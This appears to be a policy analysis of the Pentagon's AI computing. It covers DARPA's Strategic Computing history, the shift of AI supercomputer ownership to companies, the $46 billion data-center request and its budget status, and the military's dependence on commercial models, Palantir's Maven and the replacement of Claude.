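Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund promising research and see where it led, while Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted products he could show to Congress and the armed services. The program's founding plan included both approaches without reconciling them, and both men left in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts during the program to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 made matters worse.

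The technology was a problem too. The applications could not work as planned without expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's judgment using knowledge people have written down. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, saw little promise in expert systems and reduced their funding. A larger budget would probably not have saved this part of the program, because nobody knew how to make such systems reason well outside a narrow subject.

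DARPA shifted its money to computers that divide a problem among many processors, where progress was faster. It did have influence there, as two suppliers it supported, Intel and a start-up called Thinking Machines, came to hold about two-thirds of the commercial market for the largest machines of this type. Critics attributed their position to favoritism. Congressional investigators reported in 1993 that DARPA had overemphasized hardware while the software was still too primitive to make the machines useful. Strategic Computing ended quietly that June, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the following year.

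Strategic Computing produced useful technology, but not all of it was used in applications, and some applications relied on other technology. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University put the third version of their self-driving vehicle on the road, it used a laptop unconnected to the program.

### Who owns the AI supercomputers?

Governments kept their lead in one part of computing, AI supercomputers, until recently. In mid-2023 the most powerful known AI supercomputer was still Frontier, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A year later it was a Meta machine, and by March 2025 it was Colossus, which the AI developer xAI had built with 200,000 chips.

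*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Companies owned less than 40 percent of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, and the rest had mixed ownership or funding.

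The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the percentages are approximate. The actual shift was probably larger, since governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The dataset would miss a secret military system, but only an enormous one would change these percentages much. The public share also includes universities and foreign governments, and its best-known American machines belong to the Department of Energy. The dataset therefore has no separate figure for the Pentagon, whose share of the systems must be well below 15 percent.

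Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* estimates that public computing power grew by a factor of 1.8 a year during this period, compared with 2.7 for private systems. Over six years, those rates multiply public capacity by 34 and private capacity by almost 390. The government's share therefore fell even though it was buying more, as had happened with chips in the 1960s.

Cost explains much of the difference. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government systems, cost about $600 million each, while Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion. Governments usually build a few machines for research, while large technology companies often build dozens because they also serve millions of paying users, whose money helps pay for the next machines. The hardware cost of the leading systems has roughly doubled every year, so a government would have to double its budget every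 year to keep up. If the trend continued, the leading machine would cost about $25 billion in 2027 and $200 billion in 2030, although a shortage of electricity may slow this growth.

More recent figures measure ownership of AI chips worldwide, not of individual supercomputers, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Little of the remainder belongs to governments. It includes the chips of smaller cloud firms, Chinese companies and xAI, as well as an "other" category that includes national laboratories. The "sovereign AI" projects that foreign governments support, which accounted for around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, also appear to belong mostly to companies.

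### Does influence follow market share?

The Pentagon may have lost influence over computing because it lost market share. Comparing two programming languages provides a rough test. Around 1960 the Pentagon helped create COBOL, a language for business software, and required that the general-purpose computers it bought could run it. The Pentagon was then a very large customer for custom software, and COBOL spread throughout the economy. In 1984 it introduced another language, Ada, for all military systems and hoped that commercial programmers would adopt it too, but they mostly ignored it.

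In constant dollars, the Pentagon's spending on software grew more than thirtyfold between 1964 and 1990. A large budget was evidently not enough to preserve its influence once other customers were spending more. The programming language Ada is imperfect evidence of this, because it also had to displace a huge stock of existing military software and might have struggled even if the Pentagon had still dominated the market.

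Providing a large share of the funding does not guarantee control either. In 1987 American chip makers formed a research consortium, Sematech, and the federal government at first paid half of its $200 million annual budget. Sematech's planners wanted competing firms to share sensitive manufacturing knowledge, but the firms never did. The consortium turned instead to projects on which the firms would cooperate, mainly with the makers of manufacturing equipment.

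The government also changed the industry through antitrust enforcement, not only through purchasing. A 1956 settlement led AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, to license its semiconductor patents cheaply to anyone who asked. Some of the influence people attribute to military purchasing in that period therefore came from the courts and the Justice Department.

University research provides the best evidence that small sums can matter. In the 1970s and 1980s, the federal government funded about three-quarters of the mathematics and computer science research at American universities. Federal spending on computer science research totaled only $180 million in 1976, in 1995 dollars, and almost 70 percent of it was defense money. The military could shape an academic field with little more than $120 million a year because few others were paying for the research and the equipment was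 affordable. Many of the field's graduates then went into industry.

Neither condition holds for frontier models. Strategic Computing cost an average of $100 million a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta now spend that much on capital expenditure in about an hour, or three hours if the sum is tripled as a generous allowance for inflation. xAI paid about $35,000 for hardware per chip in Colossus. At that price, $100 million would buy about 2,900 chips, or 1.4 percent of the number in Colossus. The labs already have commercial customers, so they do not need the military as a first customer to bring prices down, as the chip makers did in 1962.

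Small sums could still matter in work that companies neglect or academics can't afford. Universities' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academic researchers. A grant that bought 2,900 chips would add little to a frontier lab's computing power, but it could make a university group one of the best equipped in the country. DARPA could use such grants to fund research on testing models or making them reliable under attack. It would then depend on companies to adopt the results, as it once depended on weapons managers to adopt its chips.

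## Would the Pentagon's request for its own AI data centers close the gap?

The request would not close the gap. At current prices, the $46 billion requested would build data centers with about one gigawatt of server power, roughly the size of one leading private site. The capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect in 2026 alone would build eight to sixteen times as much, depending on how much of it is for AI. Congress had provided none of the requested money by early December 2026.

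The change would be huge for the military itself. In November 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, signed a $931 million agreement with Hewlett Packard Enterprise to modernize its data centers, according to the Department of War's *DISA awards $931 million other transaction agreement for data center modernization* (2025). The AI request is almost fifty times that amount.

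### What the Pentagon wants to build

The Pentagon calls the program both Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and the AI Arsenal initiative. The largest part would pay to build secure data centers at several sites at the same time and equip them with their first supercomputers and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI models run on. The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) describes the buildings as "hardened" and accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, where people may handle the government's most closely guarded intelligence.

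The Department of War's overview of its mandatory request adds regional computing centers in the United States and abroad. They would support a "strategic training core" and operations alongside the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular function. The size of the training core would help determine whether the military could try to train frontier models itself. The Pentagon wants portable computing units in containers for troops in the field, presumably so that they can keep using AI when they lose their connection to a distant data center. It would also invest in some computing capacity that contractors own and operate.

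The Pentagon's main reason for the request is that its offices now buy GPUs separately, as needs arise, which it calls inefficient and "fiscally unsustainable". This is plausible. Suppose ten commands each need 1,000 GPUs in a busy week and 300 in a normal one. If each buys enough for its own busiest week, they need 10,000 in total. If they share, and no more than two are ever busy in the same week, they need only 4,400.

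But the saving depends on the busy weeks falling at different times, and in a major war all ten commands might need their 1,000 GPUs at once. Portable units and regional centers also make sharing harder, because an analyst in Virginia can't easily use a GPU in a container on a Pacific island. The overview gives no figures for how many of the military's GPUs are idle or how much a shared system would save, so an outsider can't check the claim.

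The inefficiency of scattered purchases is also a reason to buy centrally, but the Pentagon could do that by renting from a cloud company, so owning the machines needs a separate argument. Defence Blog argues that sensitive military work on commercial systems may be exposed to security flaws, foreign legal demands or suppliers that the Pentagon can't fully check. In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, a Pentagon official makes both arguments, calling the program an investment in "government-owned AI infrastructure to maximize federal buying power".

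The contractor-owned part somewhat weakens the argument based on ownership. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* quotes a budget description of a "government-owned and operated AI ecosystem". That description does not fit capacity that contractors would own and run. The Pentagon may mean only that it would control who uses those machines. It has not published how it would split the money between its own facilities and the contractors'.

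The computing also might not all serve the military. The overview describes the investment as "Joint and Interagency", and the official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI throughout the federal government.

### Three figures for one program

News reports have given the cost as $46 billion, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion. All three figures are correct, but the smaller two are parts of the first. The tables attached to the Department of War's overview list three entries under the title "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure":

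| Organization | Account | Budget line | Mandatory request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary | Procurement, Defense-Wide | 30, Major Equipment | $29.5 billion |
| DISA | Procurement, Defense-Wide | 21, Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $4.2 billion |
| DISA | Operation and Maintenance, Defense-Wide | 4GT9, Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion |
| Total | | | $46.0 billion |

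Adding the three published figures gives $79.7 billion, but this counts $33.7 billion twice. DefenseScoop reported the first entry as the program's spending plan, and Defence Blog treated the second as the whole program. The operating money got less attention, although it is more than a quarter of the total.

The Office of the Secretary's budget line shows a slightly higher figure, $30.5 billion of mandatory money, because it also includes $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in areas such as manufacturing and energy. Federal Budget IQ gives a slightly different figure for DISA's operating money, $12.4 billion. The difference matches the roughly $85 million for the agency's facility repairs, which the Pentagon lists under another heading.

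The tables show how the figures relate, but not what each one buys. The $29.5 billion is for the secure data centers and their first chips. The overview does not specify which entry would pay for the regional centers, the portable units or the contractor-owned capacity. Money for the contractor-owned capacity might come from the operating account, since the Pentagon would be paying for a service, but that is a guess.

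The one-paragraph justification for the $29.5 billion does not include the number of sites, the number of GPUs or a unit cost. The entry is titled "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal Strategy Development". The money for construction is in a procurement account, not in the mandatory request's military construction account, where all $407 million is for homeland defense projects such as a long-range radar.

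### What $46 billion buys

Companies usually measure the size of an AI data center by the electric power it can use, because power limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion, and everything else, including land, the building, and electrical and cooling equipment, accounts for $14 billion.

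At that price, $46 billion would buy 1.05 gigawatts. About $31 billion would go to hardware and $15 billion to the rest. This assumes the Pentagon spends all the money, including the $12.3 billion of operating money, on construction and equipment. The $33.7 billion of procurement money alone would buy 0.77 gigawatts.

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives other estimates of around $35 billion per gigawatt from Bernstein, a broker, and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Foxconn, which makes AI servers, expects a cost of up to $47 billion per gigawatt with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Some of the spread may come from whether an estimate counts only the servers' power or the whole building's.

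| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | All $46 billion buys | $33.7 billion of procurement money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | $35 billion | 1.3 GW | 1.0 GW |
| Epoch AI | $44 billion | 1.05 GW | 0.77 GW |
| Foxconn | up to $47 billion | 1.0 GW | 0.7 GW |
| Nvidia | $50–60 billion | 0.8–0.9 GW | 0.6–0.7 GW |

All four estimates are for commercial sites. The Pentagon's sites would probably cost more, since it wants hardened buildings that meet intelligence security rules, and several small sites usually cost more per gigawatt than one large one. So one gigawatt is closer to an upper limit on what the Pentagon could expect than to a middle estimate.

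At Bernstein's estimate, $46 billion would pay for about 560,000 GPUs, almost three times as many as xAI had in Colossus in March 2025. The estimate works out at $5.9 million for each 72-GPU rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, including the rack's share of the building.

Private sites have grown since then. In May 2026 the largest in Epoch AI's database was a $35 billion data center in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site. The Pentagon's request would pay for about one and a third such sites. Meta has designed its Hyperion site in Louisiana for five gigawatts, roughly five times what the Pentagon could build, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's Stargate program, a joint venture with Oracle and the investor SoftBank, had about seven gigawatts of planned capacity at an estimated cost of more than $400 billion. That is at least $57 billion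 per gigawatt, which again suggests that the Pentagon could build less than one gigawatt.

The four hyperscalers' $730 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 would buy 16.6 gigawatts at Epoch AI's price if it all went to AI data centers, or 8.3 gigawatts if half did. Some of the money is for sites that will open later, so these figures don't measure how much capacity the companies will switch on in 2026. The same is true of the Pentagon's request, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But it favors the Pentagon by setting one year of the companies' spending against $46 billion that *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes as a "multi-year" investment.

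The four companies' planned increase in capital expenditure from 2025 to 2026 is over six times the Pentagon's entire request. Quartz puts their 2025 spending at $413 billion, and their 2026 guidance is more than $300 billion higher.

A smaller share of the world's computing could still meet the Pentagon's needs, because it does not have to serve billions of consumers or sell cloud services. A gigawatt could run a great many copies of a model that a company has already trained. Whether that would be enough depends on how the military divides the capacity between running models and training them, which the budget documents do not specify.

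### Chips, power and building time

Access to GPUs might be a bigger obstacle than money. The Pentagon would have to buy from the same manufacturers as the hyperscalers, which place larger orders every year. Pooling its purchases should get it better terms than its separate offices get now, but it would still be a modest customer by comparison. It would have about $31 billion to spend on hardware over several years, while the hyperscalers together spent $210 billion in one quarter, though much of that went on things other than chips.

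Getting enough electricity to the site would be harder than paying for it. Foxconn estimates that a one-gigawatt site would use about $1.3 billion of electricity a year. The $12.3 billion of operating money could cover more than nine years of that, so the Pentagon must intend most of it for something else. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the worldwide power demand of AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's, and new sites compete for grid connections. Spreading one gigawatt over several sites would make each connection smaller but require more of them, some in other countries.

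Even the most experienced companies need time to build data centers. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but reaching full capacity can take much longer. Stargate had 0.3 gigawatts running in Texas in April 2026, and Epoch AI projects that it will have more than nine in 2029. The Pentagon has never built anything like this, and it would be building at several sites at once. It would also need security accreditation. Contractor-owned capacity could come sooner if the contractor already had a suitable building.

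Government contracting would probably add further delay. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the money it received under the law. The Senate Appropriations Committee contrasts this with faster rates for ordinary appropriations. At the same pace, $23 billion of the $46 billion would still be unobligated a year after a bill passed. If Congress acted at the end of 2026 and the Pentagon signed its last contracts a year or two later, the last sites would open around 2030.

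By then a gigawatt would be much smaller relative to the largest AI data centers. The record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continued for three years, the record would grow twelvefold.

Waiting would let the Pentagon buy better chips, but its share of the world's AI computing would probably shrink. Tech Jacks Solutions cites Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar rises by 37 percent a year, while the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. After a two-year delay, the Pentagon's money would buy almost twice as much computing, but the world would have nearly eleven times as much. The Pentagon's share would be less than a fifth of the share the same money would have bought at the start. Neither trend is certain to last, and shortages of power or money would soon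 slow the growth in capacity. But capacity is growing so much faster than performance per dollar that even after a sharp slowdown, a late buyer would end up with a smaller share.

The same improvement in chips would soon leave the data centers behind if nobody replaced their GPUs. At 37 percent a year, a dollar buys almost five times as much computing after five years. The hyperscalers pay for new chips out of revenue, but the Pentagon would need new appropriations. The Department of War's regular budget plan includes only about $1.2 billion for fiscal 2028 through 2031 in the line that holds the $29.5 billion, and that total covers all the line's programs. Later budgets could add more, and DISA could pay for some replacements from its own accounts, but under the published plan the $46 billion looks like a one-time purchase.

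The Senate committee objects to using one-time money for long-term programs like this one. Its main example is munitions, where it argues that manufacturers won't expand production without steady orders. That argument is weaker for GPUs, because private customers already give manufacturers a strong reason to expand. But the case for steady funding is stronger for data centers than for missiles, since a missile can sit in storage for years without losing most of its value.

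### Where the money stands in December 2026

The request contains no discretionary money, so the regular defense bill could fund the program only if Congress added money for it. The House Appropriations Committee gave DISA all the discretionary money it had requested, according to Federal Budget IQ, but none of that money was for the AI data centers.

The Senate Appropriations Committee did move part of the mandatory request into its draft of the regular bill. It disliked the administration's reliance on reconciliation, which it said "threatens" the Golden Dome missile defense program, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. The summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans puts the amount moved at nearly $69 billion. Several items appear to account for most of it:

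- $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts
- $9.4 billion for Golden Dome
- $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter
- $3 billion for drones from the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the summary calls the Defense Autonomous Working Group

That leaves about $10 billion. Even if all of it were for AI computing, and there is no sign that it is, it would cover less than a quarter of the $46 billion. The committee's explanatory statement lists areas where it added money to the discretionary request, from munitions and drones to shipbuilding and alliances. The list doesn't include AI computing, although the committee does not present it as complete.

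The annual authorization act could approve the program or set conditions on it, but it couldn't pay for it either. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the committees' work on the fiscal 2027 request, Congress had passed neither that act nor the defense appropriation.

The program therefore depends on reconciliation. In the summer, Federal Budget IQ noted that Congress had no bill to consider and warned that asking for the money outside the regular process "dramatically increases the risk that little if any of that funding is approved". Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* that Senate Republicans then cut back their plans for a reconciliation package before the November elections.

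On November 12 President Trump again urged Republicans to pass the full $350 billion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called that sum the minimum, and Senator Tom Cotton said Republicans would do everything possible to pass a bill before Democrats take control of Congress in January. But the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said in November that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen". His opinion matters especially because the armed services committees would write the defense part of the bill.

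The Pentagon is therefore unlikely to get the full $46 billion this way, but it could get a smaller sum. Rainey reports that some Pentagon officials are working with congressional committees on a smaller budget. AI data centers make up 13 percent of the $350 billion request. If they kept that share in a $100 billion bill, the Pentagon would get about $13 billion for them. At Epoch AI's price, that would pay for 0.3 gigawatts. Stargate's Texas site already had that much running in April.

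## How far does the military depend on commercial AI models?

The military gets its most capable AI models from private companies, and it rents much of the computing power and software it needs to use them. Until early 2026 its classified work relied on one model, Anthropic's Claude, and replacing it took more than six months. The Pentagon now has agreements with eight companies, so losing one model supplier would do less damage. But it has become more dependent on Palantir, the data analytics company whose software connects the models to military data.

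### What the military rents, and from whom

Suppose an analyst asks which of yesterday's satellite images show missile launchers. Software finds the images and sends them to a model along with the question. The model runs in a data center, often a cloud company's, on chips designed for AI. Private companies supply every layer:

| Layer | Main suppliers | How the military gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Buys some, and uses others through cloud companies |
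| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Rents |
| Models | Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | Rents access |
| Software that connects models to data | Palantir | Licenses |

The four cloud companies share a 2022 contract worth up to $9 billion, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Even with four suppliers, the military can't always move a system freely from one to another. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites a Navy cloud system that can't leave Microsoft's Azure service unless the Navy rebuilds it.

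The Pentagon's choice of models has widened quickly. In July 2025 it asked OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to build prototype agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Anthropic's Claude was the first of these companies' models to run on classified networks. By May 2026 the Pentagon had signed agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle on those networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*.

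The eight agreements give the military fewer than eight interchangeable models. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are the four companies that already held the cloud contract, and the last three mainly sell computing and access to other companies' models. Reflection is a start-up that develops open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the military needed a closed frontier model for classified work now, it would probably choose one from Google, OpenAI or SpaceX.

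### GenAI.mil and Maven

Most military users use these models through GenAI.mil, a service for office work on an unclassified network. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. About three million troops and civilian staff have access.

Pentagon officials have given conflicting figures for how many people use GenAI.mil. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that 1.7 million people had used it and that about 500,000 used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer reported more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The number of users in one week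 can't exceed the total, so one figure must be out of date or count something else, such as accounts. The number of near-daily users is a better measure of dependence, and 500,000 is about a sixth of the workforce.

These people could do their jobs without GenAI.mil, though more slowly. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said he couldn't build agents on it or connect it to his inbox. Another official had said in April that staff had already created 100,000 agents with the service. Both can be right if most of those agents are simple assistants that work only inside the portal, which staff could easily do without.

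The Maven Smart System matters more, because the military uses it to choose targets. It combines satellite images, drone footage, phone locations and other data, and provides AI tools for analyzing them, including large language models from several companies. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 with Google as its main partner. Google left the following year after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, according to Toh and Mullins.

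During the war with Iran, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or more than 340 a day. The total doesn't show how many targets the military would have found without Maven or how many strikes were mistakes, but commanders would probably not want to lose the system during such a campaign.

Maven is also spreading. More than 100,000 people use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Marine Corps widened its licensing on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the system through 2029, almost three times its original budget. That is still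 a small sum for a military program, which shows that spending is a poor measure of dependence.

### Why switching takes so long

The military can sign a contract with a new model supplier within hours, but the work it must do before people can rely on the model takes longer.

Before the military can use a commercial model, officials have to check where it runs, who can see the data and whether an attacker could get in. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) said ChatGPT was due on the platform in early July 2026. It arrived about eight weeks late, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. That was for unclassified work. Classified networks have stricter rules, and a model needs separate approval for each level of secrecy.

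Engineers have to connect a model to databases and other software, then write instructions that make it respond in a usable form. Two models can answer the same instructions differently, so engineers have to repeat much of this work when they switch models. Suppose a planning tool sends a model 200 kinds of request, and one analyst needs two days to test and adjust the instructions for each kind. Switching that one tool would take 400 working days, even if the new model is better.

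Staff also learn which questions a model handles well and where it tends to make mistakes, and they arrange their work accordingly. One official told Vincent that his team may not bring him a document unless they have run it through AI at least once. The team can easily keep that rule when the model changes, but they have to relearn when to distrust the new model's answers, which is a safety problem in targeting.

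### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon tested its dependence on commercial AI models in 2026, when it excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

President Trump gave the military six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude, which was already part of many military and national security systems, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Scientific American reported that the military had a new supplier within hours of the blacklisting, when OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks.

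Moving the military's work off Anthropic's products was much harder. On March 17 Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the ones used in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The war had begun on February 28. If the 38 days in which the military struck 13,000 targets began then, they ended in early April, before the replacement could have started. The military therefore appears to have used Anthropic's products throughout that campaign, even though it had just labeled the company a security risk.

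It could do so because Anthropic kept supplying the model. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat operations. If Anthropic had cut off access immediately, the military would have gone weeks or months without an equivalent tool inside Maven. A hostile or bankrupt supplier could therefore cause more disruption than this episode did.

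Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The six-month period that began in early March had already ended, so the removal was running slightly late. According to Stanley's timetable, the change inside Maven began no earlier than mid-April. If "months ago" means July or before, the change took less than four months, which is fast for military software.

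Michael didn't specify whether his 90 percent figure counted systems, users or requests, and the remaining 10 percent may include the hardest cases. He also led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he has a reason to make the removal look easy. In late October, Toh and Mullins still doubted that the military had ended its reliance on Claude. But the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing it date from March, when the work had barely started. Michael's account is more recent and more specific, so the removal is probably complete or nearly complete.

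Whether the military lost capability is harder to judge. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. An unnamed official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took him four hours on government systems, but he blamed GenAI.mil's restrictions, not its models. Neither described a test of the models on the same task.

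### Too little computing, and a tight budget

Approving more models helps only if the military has the computing capacity to run them. In May 2026 Stanley called that capacity a bottleneck and said his biggest fear was failing to keep up with troops' demand for AI. During the Iran war, use of the military's networks had quadrupled, and AI agents were processing 894 million tokens a day. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and most are shorter than a word.

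At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 900 million tokens a day would cost about $9,000, a small order for a commercial supplier. The price of running models is therefore very unlikely to have been the main problem. The more likely constraint is that classified data must stay on machines approved for it, and the military has few of those. It can't use a cloud company's spare capacity on other machines for this data.

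In September Stanley said the shortage affects the whole industry. He wanted the military to choose models of the right size for each task, since running a large model to sort routine email wastes scarce chips. This would relieve the shortage sooner than new buildings could, but the military would have to approve and maintain more models. His office is still responsible for solving the problem, although the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America.

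The military's use of commercial AI is also vulnerable to budget pressure. Lackey, whose company Onebrief sells software to the military, argues that the Iran war has drained the operating accounts that pay for AI software, training and maintenance. In May the Pentagon put the cost of the war at $29 billion and acknowledged that the figure was incomplete. The head of the Navy said the service was already cutting training exercises, flight hours and instruction for recruits. Commanders facing such cuts may also decide not to renew software licenses.

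Lackey is right that software and training compete for the same money, but the effect seems uneven. GenAI.mil kept growing through the summer, and Maven is a long-term program with its own place in the budget. The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licenses on the first day of the new fiscal year. Tight budgets probably most affect the smaller products that individual commands buy for themselves, such as Onebrief's. If so, they also reduce competition among vendors, because a command that can't afford a second planning tool will use the one that headquarters already pays for.

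Renting software makes the military more exposed to funding cuts. A command that stops paying for a software license can lose access on the day the license expires, whereas a command that stops paying for truck maintenance still has the trucks for a while.

### Is renting a mistake?

Toh and Mullins think the problem began long before AI. During the Second World War, government planners set prices and decided which companies got scarce materials. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly left technology development to companies and lost much of its own capacity to build and maintain weapons and manage purchases. It expected competition to lower costs, but after the Cold War, defense budgets shrank, the industry merged into a few dominant firms, and costs didn't fall.

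They see the same thing happening with AI. They argue that the military has limited ability to inspect or control the models and data behind decisions about whom to attack, because it mostly rents the technology. Toh and Ayoub similarly warn in their Brennan Center report that companies keep so much of their systems secret that the Pentagon may lack the data to test them properly. Toh helped write both works, so they aren't independent, but the concern doesn't depend on his authority, because a buyer who can't see how a model was trained will find it harder to predict where it will fail.

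The Pentagon's leaders have taken the opposite approach. Their January 2026 AI strategy relies on leading commercial models but aims to make each one easy to replace, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. Under the strategy, officials are to favor suppliers that can deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. The strategy also requires "modular open architectures", in which parts connect in standard ways so that the military can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Michael has since said that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute with Anthropic.

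The strategy is meant to protect the military from one company that raises its prices, falls behind or refuses a task. Toh and Mullins have a partly different concern, the military's dependence on the industry as a whole. Being able to switch models easily doesn't help if every available model has the same hidden flaw, or if every supplier is short of chips at once.

The military's experience with developing its own models doesn't clearly support Toh and Mullins. Before GenAI.mil, the military had what Mazol called "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere, and about 80,000 people were using generative AI. That number has since grown more than twentyfold. Some of the growth comes from official pressure to use AI and from the spread of chatbots, but a military laboratory probably couldn't have matched Gemini on its own budget.

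Private suppliers also fail. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets with AI. It never got an effective prototype and later transferred the contract to another company, Anduril. The Army could recognize that failure because soldiers could try on the headsets. Noticing that a model misses one launcher in fifty is much harder and takes the kind of expertise that Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild.

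The removal of Claude is evidence that the Pentagon's strategy works for models. Engineers replaced the model inside Maven within months, in wartime, and the system kept working. They could do this because the rest of Maven stayed in place. Nobody has shown that the military could replace Maven itself. While making its models easier to replace, the military has made it harder to replace Palantir, which builds Maven. A competitor would have to reconnect Maven's many data sources and retrain more than 100,000 users, and the older systems that might have served as a fallback are disappearing.

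### What would reduce the dependence

Four remedies come up most often, and each works on a different layer:

| Remedy | Reduces dependence on | Leaves dependence on |
|---|---|---|
| Several model suppliers | Any one model developer | The AI industry, cloud companies, Palantir |
| Open-weight models | A developer's continued service | Chip makers, and developers for the next version |
| Government-owned computing | Cloud companies | Chip makers, model developers, Palantir |
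| In-house expertise and control of data | Palantir and other contractors | Chip makers, model developers |

The Pentagon has gone furthest with the first option, lining up alternative models, but its value depends on how ready those models are. Having an agreement already signed saves little time, since OpenAI's took hours to reach while switching models took months. A second model that is already approved, connected and tested inside Maven could take over in days. Keeping one ready requires doing the integration work twice and repeating the tests whenever either model changes, so the military can probably do this only for its most important systems.

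Several suppliers may also end up asking for similar terms. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, but after pressure from inside and outside the company it added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. Having three suppliers protects the Pentagon less if their employees and customers all object to the same uses.

An open-weight model is the best protection against a sudden cutoff, because the military has its own copy and the developer can't withdraw it. The military can run that copy on a network with no outside connection and study how it behaves without asking permission. But the strongest models are closed, so the military would have to accept a weaker one. It would also rely on a company to release the next version, because training its own model would cost far more than running an existing one. Open-weight models therefore make more sense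 as a reserve, and for routine tasks where a smaller model is good enough. Using smaller models for those tasks would also fit Stanley's wish to save computing capacity.

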